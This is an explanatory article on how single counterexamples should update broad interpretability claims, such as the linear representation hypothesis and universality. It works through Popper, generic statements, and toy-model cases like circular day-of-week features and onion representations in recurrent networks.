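# How single counterexamples should update broad empirical claims in interpretability

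## What are the claims, the toy models and the exceptions in question?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. People choose a network's architecture, training data and training procedure, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that these choices determine how it learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore examine trained networks and summarize their findings in broad claims, such as that networks store concepts in a certain form or that separately trained networks arrive at the same mechanism. Each claim rests on a limited sample of networks. For several of the best-known claims, someone has since found a network that seems to fall under the claim but behaves differently, and researchers disagree about what such a counterexample proves.

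### Activations, directions and subspaces

A neural network performs calculations on lists of numbers using layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a separate factor, called a weight, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the network's outputs fit the training data. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with each input to the network.

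Suppose a layer of two neurons receives the numbers 1 and 3. The first neuron has the weights −1 and 1, so its sum is −1 + 3 = 2. The second has the weights 1 and 0, so its sum is 1. ReLU changes neither, so the activations are (2, 1). This pair is a point in a plane with one axis per neuron. The plane is the layer's activation space, and every input to the layer gives a point in it. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and their activation spaces have as many dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, which for these four weights is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 0), or about 1.73.

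A direction in activation space is an arrow from the origin, which represents a fixed mixture of neurons. Suppose that in this small layer the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "the verb is in the past tense". To measure how strongly the activations (2, 1) express that property, we multiply the matching entries and add the results, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. To strengthen the property by 5, we add five copies of the arrow. The activations become (2 + 3, 1 + 4) = (5, 5), and the reading rises to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Suppose also that the direction (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to the first, stands for another property. Its reading is −1 both before and after the change. If networks store properties in this way, researchers can measure or alter one property without affecting the others, which is a large part of the appeal of directions.

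A linear subspace is the set of all points reachable from the origin by adding multiples of chosen directions. A single direction gives a line through the origin, and two different directions give a plane. Some properties would fit badly on a line. For example, the hours of the day run in a cycle, so they fit better on a circle, which needs a plane.

### What interpretability researchers look for

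A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or the language of a sentence. A single neuron is the obvious place to look for one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many neurons in an image classifier that each respond to one recognisable thing, but also a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such mixed neurons are common, and they are the main reason researchers now search for features along directions that combine several neurons.

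There is no agreed definition of a feature beyond this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as units that one cannot break down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues accept any geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and causally affects it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and thought it wise not to settle on one too early. They also note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The same activations may therefore look like one circular feature to a critic of the linear view and two linear features to a defender.

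A circuit is a group of features or components, connected by weights, that together carry out a computation. For example, Olah and colleagues trace how a network builds detectors for long curves from earlier detectors for lines and shorter curves.

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of tool, probes and interventions. A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. Given the activations for a few thousand sentences, each labelled with its tense, a probe on the two-neuron layer could learn the direction (0.6, 0.8). Its success would show that the activations contain information about tense, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers use an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the network's internal state. For example, they can add five times this vector to the activations, and if the network then writes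 in the past tense, the direction affects its behaviour. Another intervention is ablation, in which the researcher deletes a component and checks whether performance suffers.

### Toy models and modular addition

These tools give partial answers about large language models. Nobody can list all the inputs such a model might receive, and an analysis that finds one pathway behind a behaviour can easily miss others. Many researchers therefore work on toy models, which are small networks trained or built to do a simple artificial task so that they can be fully analysed.

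Toy models can be very small. In its simplest version, the one Elhage and colleagues built takes in five numbers, each standing for one feature, compresses them into two activations and then has to reconstruct the five. The whole network consists of the activations h = Wx and the reconstruction x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where x is the list of five inputs, W is a table of ten weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of five constants. Because the researchers made up the features, they know what the network ought to contain, which nobody knows for a language model.

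The most popular task for toy models is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). The ordinary sum is 14, and subtracting 12 leaves 2, just as six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. The clock face also suggests a geometric way to get the answer. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. One of the disputes is whether trained networks compute the answer this way.

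In experiments the modulus is usually a prime number larger than 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained a one-layer network on 30 percent of them and tested it on the rest. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, with no indication that 8 comes after 7. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of this kind and compare the task to solving a Sudoku, because the network sees part of the table and has to fill in the blanks. It can memorise the entries it has seen, but that alone does not fill in the others, so a network that gets the unseen questions right must have picked up some regularity. Because there are so few possible questions, a researcher can check a proposed account of that regularity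 against every one of them.

Toy models are also quick to train. Power and colleagues note that a single graphics processor is enough to repeat their experiments quickly, so one can train the same network dozens of times from different random weights and see what changes. It is still an open question which findings carry over to large models. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) write in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if different networks converge on the same solutions, lessons from small models will transfer to the large models in practical use, and if they do not, the field should put its effort into automated methods that work on large models directly. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about their own results, writing that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The same caution applies to counterexamples, many of which also come from toy models.

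### The four claims

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), its appeal probably owes much to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that in a network's word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" nearly matches the step from "man" to "woman". Olah and colleagues stated the general claim in 2020, and Elhage and colleagues popularised its current name in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted five papers using the phrase by the end of that year and 612 by December 2025. In 2024 Smith distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The exceptions are features with some other shape, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

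Universality is the claim that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues gave its best-known statement in 2020, crediting earlier work on "convergent learning". Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways, from a weak form, in which networks share underlying principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. The exception to universality came from modular addition, where Zhong and colleagues found networks that use a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues had worked out.

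The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns pruning, which means deleting most of a trained network's weights, often with little harm to its accuracy. Networks that start out equally sparse are usually hard to train. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a dense network with random initial weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from those same initial weights, matches the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its initial weights were a lucky draw. In deeper networks, the standard search for winning tickets could fail. Frankle and Carbin themselves reported that at higher learning rates (larger weight updates) it worked only if the rate rose gradually at the start of training.

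The fourth claim is an explanation of grokking, the name Power and colleagues gave in January 2022 to generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed the delay to the weight norm. On their account, the solutions that generalize lie close to one particular norm. A network that starts with much larger weights first reaches a nearby solution that fits only the training data, then moves slowly towards the right norm. This movement is typically driven by weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. As an exception, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites a report by Golechha of grokking without weight decay, in networks whose norm was increasing.

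### Why one exception does not settle the matter

Most of these claims are less strict than "all networks do X", which a single sound exception would contradict. Olah and colleagues, for example, stated universality as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", without specifying how many models or how close the analogy must be. They called their claims "deliberately speculative" and defended stating a strong version of what one believes, even at the risk of being wrong. They cited the precedent of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third turned out to be badly mistaken.

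Bold claims of that kind are useful early in a field, but they leave later readers unsure what evidence would refute them. Lee and colleagues complain that researchers have not consistently treated the linear representation hypothesis as falsifiable, and that its weak form, which most papers rely on in practice, is loose enough to cover nearly all the work done under the name. How much should one exception, quite possibly from a network with a few thousand weights, count against a claim that was not explicitly universal?

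## Which kinds of claim can one counterexample refute?

Whether one counterexample can refute a claim depends on the claim's logical form, which interpretability researchers often leave open. "Networks represent features as directions" could mean that networks represent every feature this way, that they represent most features this way, or that they normally do so. One feature represented as a circle refutes the claim about every feature but hardly affects the claim about most features.

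### Universal claims and existence claims

Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) gives the standard account of the simplest case. No number of black ravens can prove that all ravens are black, because the next one might be white, but a single white raven proves by deduction that the claim is false. Popper called this an asymmetry between verification and falsification. He compared natural laws to prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines, and one such machine would refute it. The more a law rules out, the more informative it is about the world. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is therefore more informative than the weak form, and also easier to refute.

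The asymmetry is reversed for existence claims. One white raven proves that white ravens exist, but no search can prove that none exist, because nobody can search the whole world. Popper's example from science is hafnium (element 72), which chemists failed to find until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. Their failures were no evidence against its existence, because they did not know what to look for.

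A complete search is possible if the claim covers few enough cases. The smallest model of Elhage and colleagues has ten weights in its table W. Keeping or deleting each weight gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subnetworks, and a computer can test them all. A network with a million weights has too many subnetworks to test, since their number is about 300,000 digits long.

Some claims combine the two forms. The philosopher John Watkins called them "all-and-some" statements, and *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) quotes the example "For every metal there is a melting point". Refuting this would require a metal and a proof that it melts at no temperature. Finding that tungsten is still solid at 3,000 degrees Celsius doesn't refute it, since tungsten melts at around 3,400. The lottery ticket hypothesis has the same form, since it says that every dense network of a certain kind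 contains a winning ticket. If a pruning method finds no ticket in some network, a better method might still find one.

All this assumes that the exception is genuine. Popper admitted that one can always escape a refutation by adding an assumption or changing a definition, and proposed that scientists adopt rules against doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* says that one genuine counter-instance is enough in logic, but that a single conflicting observation is never enough in practice, because the observation may be wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already stressed that an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with other assumptions.

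### Rates and generic claims

A claim about a rate allows for exceptions. If 95 percent of networks trained on a task learn the same algorithm, we should occasionally see one that learns a different algorithm. But if three out of ten randomly chosen networks differ, the claim is doubtful, because a true rate of 95 percent would produce three or more exceptions in only about 1 percent of such samples. This calculation works only for random samples. A researcher who tries many unusual settings until one gives an exception has learned that exceptions exist, but very little about how common they are.

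Most claims in interpretability mention neither "all" nor a rate. Linguists call general claims of this kind generics, and Olah and colleagues' statement of universality is one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* shows that no fixed percentage separates true generics from false ones. "Ravens are black" is true despite occasional albinos. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them, yet "ducks are female" is false. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true although only about 1 percent of ticks do, while "books are paperbacks" is false although more than 80 percent of books are.

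Philosophers disagree about what makes a generic claim such as "dogs have four legs" true, and their theories differ on whether exceptions count against it. In one family of theories, a generic describes what is normal for a kind. "Dogs have four legs" is true because each dog would have four if things went normally for it, so a three-legged dog does not refute it. These theories are hard to apply to neural networks because nobody has defined normal training, and someone defending a claim could call almost any network that contradicts it abnormal.

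On Ariel Cohen's probabilistic account, one way for a generic to be true is for a randomly chosen member of the kind to be more likely than not to have the property. This must also hold in every important subgroup, so "bees are sterile" is false because queens are fertile, even though most bees are sterile workers. By this standard, an exception that holds for a whole architecture would count much more against a generic than a single odd training run would. However, experiments suggest that ordinary speakers do not apply the subgroup rule.

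Sarah-Jane Leslie proposes that the kind of exception matters as well as the number. In *Generics Articulate Default Generalizations* (2012), she distinguishes exceptions that simply lack the property, such as a tick without Lyme disease, from exceptions that have an equally noticeable property in its place, such as a book that is a hardcover instead of a paperback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this idea needs more empirical testing. If the idea is right, a network that never learns modular addition is a weak exception to the claim that networks learn it with a particular algorithm. A network that learns it perfectly with a different algorithm, as in the case Zhong and colleagues reported, is a much stronger exception.

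People also infer more from a generic than they require as evidence for it. In experiments the encyclopedia describes, people often accepted a generic about an unfamiliar animal when 50, 30 or even 10 percent of the animals had the property. Other people, who heard only the generic, estimated that the property was very common, often that 100 percent of the animals had it. The same could easily happen with "networks do X". An author may write it based on a few networks, and readers may take it to cover nearly all networks. A counterexample can then correct the readers' beliefs even if the author's sentence is still true.

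### Claims that hold other things being equal

Scientists often qualify a claim with "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes two uses of the phrase. In a comparative law, such as "other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely", the other factors must stay the same. A randomized experiment can test such a law even if some of those factors are unknown, because random assignment spreads them evenly over the two groups. Toy models are well suited to these experiments, because a researcher can train a hundred networks with large initial weights and a hundred with small ones, keep everything else the same, and compare how long they take to generalize. If there is no difference, that is strong evidence against the comparative claim, at least for networks of that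 kind.

An exclusive law holds only when interfering factors are absent. For example, planets move in ellipses if no force other than the sun's gravity noticeably affects them. If the law lists all the factors it excludes, it amounts to a universal claim with scope conditions, and a single exception that meets those conditions refutes it. Often nobody can give a complete list, as with the claim that birds can fly, which has exceptions for penguins, birds with broken wings, birds covered in oil, and indefinitely many other cases.

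Laws with such an open-ended clause face a well-known dilemma. They are false without the clause, because they have exceptions, but with it they seem to mean only "X, except when not X", which is true whatever happens. The philosopher Marc Lange compares this to a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and adds a new excuse after each failure, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March", until it is clear that the runner has not claimed anything.

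Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried to rule out such empty claims. They allow someone to add "other things being equal" to a claim only if that person can explain each exception by a factor for which there is independent evidence. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, reply that this test is too easy to pass. An example is the absurd law that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball does not, but its molecular structure explains why, and we have independent evidence of that structure. The law therefore passes the test, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. They conclude that nobody has an acceptable account of how to save such laws from triviality.

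Lange is more optimistic, arguing that scientists in a field share an understanding of which disturbances count, even if they never write them all down. Ecologists, for example, have a law that larger islands hold more species, and they do not abandon it because of an island full of crowded chicken farms, since everyone in the field knows that the law is not about farms. Interpretability is a much younger field, and its researchers do not yet agree on what the disturbances are. Some would treat an unusual architecture or an artificial task as irrelevant, while others would treat it as a fair test. Until they agree, an unwritten clause does little to keep a claim from becoming trivial, and it is safer to write the conditions down before anyone finds an exception. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made it a central question whether researchers may add conditions afterwards.

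*Generic Generalizations in Science* argues that many supposed laws of this kind are really generics, because they have the same grammatical form as generics and support similar inferences. That would explain why the two literatures face the same problem, but somebody would still have to say which exceptions count, whether the claims are read as laws or as generics.

### Causes and guarantees

Whether one counterexample refutes a causal claim depends on what "A causes B" means. One case of B without A refutes the claim that A is necessary for B, and one case of A without B refutes the claim that A is sufficient for B. Refuting one of these claims does not refute the other. For example, a network that groks without weight decay refutes the claim that weight decay is necessary for grokking, but not the claim that it is one cause among several or that it speeds grokking up.

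Sufficiency claims are usually too strong when taken literally. Striking a damp match does not light it, so a careful claim would say that striking a match is sufficient to light it if the match is dry and there is enough oxygen. This brings back the problem of listing conditions. Necessity claims do not have this problem, so they are often the easiest causal claims to test with a toy model.

A guarantee that a method works is a universal claim. For example, it might say that a network uses every property a probe finds in it, or that a simplified copy of a layer works the same way as the layer whenever their outputs match. One case where the method gives its usual sign of success but the conclusion is wrong refutes the guarantee. The method may still be right most of the time, but that is a claim about a rate. Finding a counterexample requires knowing the right answer independently, and toy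 models help with this.

### Superposition without a nonlinear function

Two recent toy models show this in practice. One concerns superposition, Elhage and colleagues' term for a network representing more features than its activation space has dimensions. Their smallest model represents five features as arrows in a plane. In the tidiest solution, the arrows have equal length and are spaced 72 degrees apart.

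Suppose the arrows have length 1 and only one feature is active, with the value 1. Multiplying its arrow by each of the five gives a reading of 1 for the active feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the two arrows on the far side. The last four readings should be 0. Their errors are called interference, and the sum of the squared errors is 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 1.5. Most of that comes from the negative readings, which ReLU replaces with zero, cutting the total to about 0.19. Without ReLU the errors remain, and the network does better to represent two features at right angles and ignore the rest. Elhage and colleagues therefore wrote that superposition "doesn't occur in linear models".

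In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein set out to challenge two general assumptions that readers might take from earlier work on superposition. The first is that a space can represent no more features than the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into it. They acknowledge that Elhage and colleagues made only the weaker claim that superposition uses almost perpendicular directions. The second assumption is that superposition depends on a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, applied to each output separately.

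Roe and Goldstein's model has 100 inputs, a two-dimensional middle layer and no ReLU. Each training example has one target feature with a value between 0 and 1. Each of the other 99 features is active with a set probability, but with a value of at most 0.1. The decisive change is that the training objective counts only the error on the target. With the probability set to 95 percent, nearly every example contained interference, and the network still gave all 100 features some direction in the plane. They then switched on one feature at a time and checked whether its own output was the largest, which was true for 31 of the 100. When the other features were active less often during training, more than 50 passed.

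The failures occur because a hundred evenly spaced arrows are only 3.6 degrees apart, so neighbours give almost the same reading. If one arrow has length 1 and its neighbour has length 1.01, then testing the first arrow's feature gives a reading of 1 for that arrow and 1.01 × cos 3.6°, or about 1.008, for the neighbour. If all the arrows have exactly the same length, each feature gives the highest reading in its own test, however many features there are.

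Roe and Goldstein spent only about 30 hours on the work and say they are not confident in it, but because of that geometry, their conclusion does not depend on the details of the training runs. Anyone can draw arrows of equal length around a circle and check that the correct one gives the largest reading. A plane has room for only two almost perpendicular directions, since among any three lines through a point, two meet at 60 degrees or less, so even the original model, with its five features, exceeded the supposed limit.

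Several readers objected to the new training objective. One called it cheating because the original claim about linear models concerned networks that have to reconstruct all their inputs, and such networks do not show superposition. Another reported that colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried almost the same objective and always found that it made the task unrealistically easy. Unlike a real network, a network trained this way does not have to keep inactive features from appearing active. Roe agreed that the setting was entirely different. The post concedes that picking out the target works like a hidden nonlinear step.

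The objection is right about the original experiment, which stands. It does not protect the general assumptions from the counterexample, because they did not mention the training objective. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, where a network stores features as directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear calculation can also read them back. If only k out of m features are active at once, older results show that the number of neurons needed is at most proportional to k log(m/k), provided the features can be read nonlinearly. For a million features with ten active at a time, k log(m/k) is only about 115. Roe and Goldstein read their model nonlinearly, by picking the largest of 100 outputs. Their model therefore refutes a limit on how many directions a space can hold, but it leaves open how many features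 a linear calculation could recover accurately.

### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

The other toy model, from Anthropic, tests a method. A transcoder replaces one layer of a network. Researchers train it to predict the layer's output from the layer's input while using only a few of its features at a time, which makes the calculation easier to follow. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) asks whether a transcoder that gives the right outputs also works the same way as the layer it replaces.

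Olah used a layer whose mechanism is known exactly. It computes the absolute value of each number as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) (for x = −0.5, this is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these same two terms for each number. Olah then repeated one input, p, many times in the training data. This input had a 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, absent from the original layer, that responded to p as a whole and produced the entire answer for it.

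The extra feature has the form p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b), where p·x is the sum of the first three inputs. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the input p gives ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, so the feature correctly outputs p. If only one or two of the three inputs are 1, the feature stays at 0. Producing the same output the ordinary way takes three active features instead of one, so a training objective that rewards using few features favours the extra feature.

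If the first input drops from 1 to 0.9, the original layer's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. The transcoder's extra feature now gives ReLU(2.9 − 2) = 0.9, so all three of its outputs drop to 0.9. Someone who studied the transcoder would wrongly conclude that each of the layer's first three outputs depends on all three inputs. To look for a remedy, Olah compared the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder, which show how each output responds to a small change in each input. When training also penalised differences between them, the extra feature disappeared, although some ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah does not expect an exact match to be desirable in real networks, where superposition probably blurs the Jacobian.

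The result refutes the guarantee that a transcoder with accurate outputs and few active features has the layer's mechanism. It does not show how often transcoders go wrong in language models, and Olah describes the note as very preliminary. Olah also says this kind of error requires a repeated input in the transcoder's training data and training that rewards the use of few features. One counterexample could refute either requirement. For example, a transcoder that invented such a feature without any repeated input would refute the first.

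### Why size is no defence

The counterexamples refute the claims even though both networks are tiny and large ones may behave differently, because the claims were not restricted by size. A limit on how many features fit into a space applies to two dimensions as much as to two thousand, and a guarantee for transcoders applies to every layer that someone replaces with one. To exclude small networks, a defender would have to specify the size at which the claim begins to hold and give some reason why size should matter. That would be a new claim that needs its own evidence.

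The small size of Olah's example also makes the error visible. Olah wrote the layer to compute absolute values, so the extra feature must come from the transcoder. In a language model, nobody would know the true mechanism, and researchers could easily mistake the same feature for a discovery. To trust a transcoder there, a researcher needs evidence that repeated data has not caused this kind of error, and the number of weights in the model does not provide it.

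The table assumes throughout that the exception is genuine.

| Form of the claim | What refutes it | What only limits or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| All networks do X | One network that does not | An exception outside the stated scope conditions |
| Most networks, or 95 percent, do X | Too many exceptions in a representative sample | A single exception |
| Networks do X (generic) | Depends on the reading; for example, evidence that X is not normal | An isolated exception, especially a network that simply fails at the task |
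| Other things being equal, more A leads to more B | A controlled comparison in which A changes and B does not respond | A comparison in which other factors also changed |
| Networks do X unless something interferes | Nothing, until someone specifies what counts as interference | An exception with an independently supported explanation |
| Some network does X | A complete search of a limited domain, or a proof that there is none | A failed search |
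| Every network contains an X | One network, with proof that it contains none | A failed search in one network |
| A is necessary for B | One case of B without A | Evidence that A is not sufficient for B |
| A is sufficient for B | One case of A without B | Evidence that B also has other causes |
| A method's success guarantees the right answer | One success with a wrong answer | A failure that the method itself detects |

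## Did the known exceptions refute the linear representation hypothesis?

Whether the known exceptions refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on how it is worded. It had no settled wording when the first exceptions appeared, and one of its originators reworded it soon afterwards. The two best-studied exceptions, circular representations in language models and a code in small recurrent networks that relies on a vector's size instead of its direction, contradict different versions of the hypothesis.

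### The wording before the exceptions

In the 2022 definition by Elhage and colleagues, each feature has a direction W and a strength x, and the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The activations (2, 1) from the two-neuron example fit this definition, since they equal 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + (−1) × (−0.8, 0.6).

This definition leaves open how many features behave this way, and even Smith's strong form, that all of them do, can be read in more than one way. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, take it to mean that linear encodings are enough to explain how a network works. Barez and colleagues use a looser version, in which directions must be the best way to represent every concept but their sum only has to match the activations approximately. A feature that curves slightly would refute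 the stricter reading but perhaps not the looser one.

The word "direction" is also ambiguous, because it can mean an arrow that researchers add to the activations to strengthen a property or one that they multiply the activations by to measure it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that these arrows are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as a list of numbers. Suppose both arrows are (0.6, 0.8) in the two-neuron layer, and we double the first neuron's activation and halve the weights that read from it, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The arrow for adding becomes (1.2, 0.8), because the same change now takes twice as much of the first neuron. The arrow for measuring becomes (0.3, 0.8), because each unit of that neuron now counts for half as much. Adding the first arrow once still raises the measurement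 by 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, but the two arrows no longer point the same way.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, about adding, about measuring, about sums of many features and about subspaces. Their example is a study by Arditi and colleagues, who looked for the direction behind a language model's refusals. In one experiment the researchers added a vector at its full length, and in another they removed its direction and ignored its length, but they reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. If evidence for one claim in the family does not support the others, then a counterexample to one does not refute the others either.

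### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues tested whether one direction is enough for every feature in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They first had to define a feature that truly needs two dimensions, since two separate one-dimensional features also fill a plane. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. A circle meets neither condition, so it is irreducible. At its rightmost point the height must be zero, so one coordinate restricts the other, however the axes are rotated.

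Engels and colleagues looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few arrows from a large collection. Two arrows are enough to span a circle, but most points on it would then need both. Because training rewards using few arrows for each activation, the autoencoder tends to learn many arrows spread around the circle. The researchers therefore grouped arrows that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. The days and months also did so in Mistral 7B, a newer model with seven billion weights.

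They then checked whether models use the circles. They asked 49 questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, so its circles evidently do not help it with these sums. In the two better models, the researchers moved the activations to another day's position on the circle and set everything else to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. The circle therefore carried most of what those layers passed on about the starting day.

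No single direction could represent this circle of days. With seven days evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart. If Monday is at 1 on the horizontal axis, Tuesday and Sunday both land at 0.62. A tilted axis would separate them, but moving forward one day would then increase the value for some days and decrease it for others. The claim that every feature is one-dimensional is therefore false in these models.

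It is less clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and they do not know whether few exist or their method misses them. Real activations also never satisfy the definition exactly, so the researchers had to measure how reducible each feature was.

### A definition that allows circles

The first version of that paper, from May 2024, was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Chris Olah, who had helped write the 2022 definition, responded that July in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the definition had combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and he kept only the second.

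On the new definition, a representation is linear if it has two properties. "Composition as addition" means that a network represents several features at once by adding their representations. "Intensity as scaling" means that a feature's strength changes only the length of its representation, with stronger features having longer ones. A circle representing the days of the week can have both properties. Each day is a ray from the centre, distance from the centre gives the intensity, and moving around the circle changes the day. A researcher who looks only for "Tuesday" will still find a direction, which is Tuesday's ray.

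The circles in Engels and colleagues' data seem to work this way. In GPT-2, the radius varied with a kind of intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone. In Mistral 7B, they also moved the activations to points at many angles and distances from the centre, including points the model would not normally produce, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. Engels and colleagues now agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a small linear subspace, and they added "One-Dimensionally" to their paper's title.

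Olah kept this half of the definition for a practical reason. Most interpretability methods need little change if some features have several dimensions. But if features do not add and scale, "it's back to the drawing board", because researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret a network's weights.

The new definition leaves open whether a circle is one feature or several. Olah suggested that continuity would favour counting it as one, for instance if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues report a similar test in Mistral 7B. The phrase "very early on" moved a day's activations towards the day before, and "very late on" moved them towards the day after.

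Olah's definition excludes any code in which changing a vector's length changes its meaning. Because he wrote it in reply to a counterexample, readers may suspect that he made it to fit, but he published it a month before Csordás and colleagues reported a code of the kind it excludes.

### Symbols stored by size

Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one item at a time and keep their memory in a single list of numbers, the hidden state. Each network read up to nine symbols, chosen at random from a set of 30, and then had to repeat them in order, receiving each symbol it produced as its next input. The researchers trained five networks at each of six sizes, with 48 to 1,024 numbers in the hidden state. The smallest networks repeated 95 percent of new sequences without a mistake, those with 64 numbers repeated 97 percent, and the larger ones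 repeated practically all of them.

They first hypothesized that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. Suppose the network reads x-d-y-c in one run and b-q-a-r in another. If positions 1 and 3 have their own subspaces, copying the contents of those subspaces from the second run into the first should make the network repeat b-d-a-c. The researchers trained a rotation of the hidden state to find the best candidates for these subspaces, without changing the network. Copying the contents of these candidates worked almost perfectly in the largest networks and never in the smallest.

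They next considered that the network might store pairs of neighbouring symbols, such as b-d and d-a. After producing b, the network could look up the pair that begins with b to find the next symbol. Stored pairs explained the medium-sized networks but not those with 48 or 64 numbers.

The third hypothesis came from looking at the gates, which set how much of each new input enters the hidden state. In the largest networks, the gates shut sharply, and different parts of the hidden state froze at different positions. But in a network of size 64, all the gates closed slowly together, so each symbol entered with a smaller magnitude than the one before. Csordás and colleagues proposed that networks like this one use the magnitude of a symbol's representation to mark its position. They called this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

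To test it, they learned one vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. They then replaced a symbol by subtracting its vector and adding the new symbol's vector, both multiplied by the scale for that position. The table gives the share of sequences that were entirely correct after each kind of intervention, averaged over five networks.

| What the intervention assumes | Size 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
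|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A scale for each position (onion) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

### A worked example

Take only two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and let each symbol enter at 0.4 times the size of the one before. Csordás and colleagues used the same factor in a simplified model of their own. The sequence B-A-B becomes

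1 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (0.4, 1.16).

The second number is larger, so the network outputs B. It then subtracts B at full size, which leaves (0.4, 0.16). Now the first number is larger, so it outputs A and subtracts 0.4 × A. This leaves (0, 0.16), and the last output is B.

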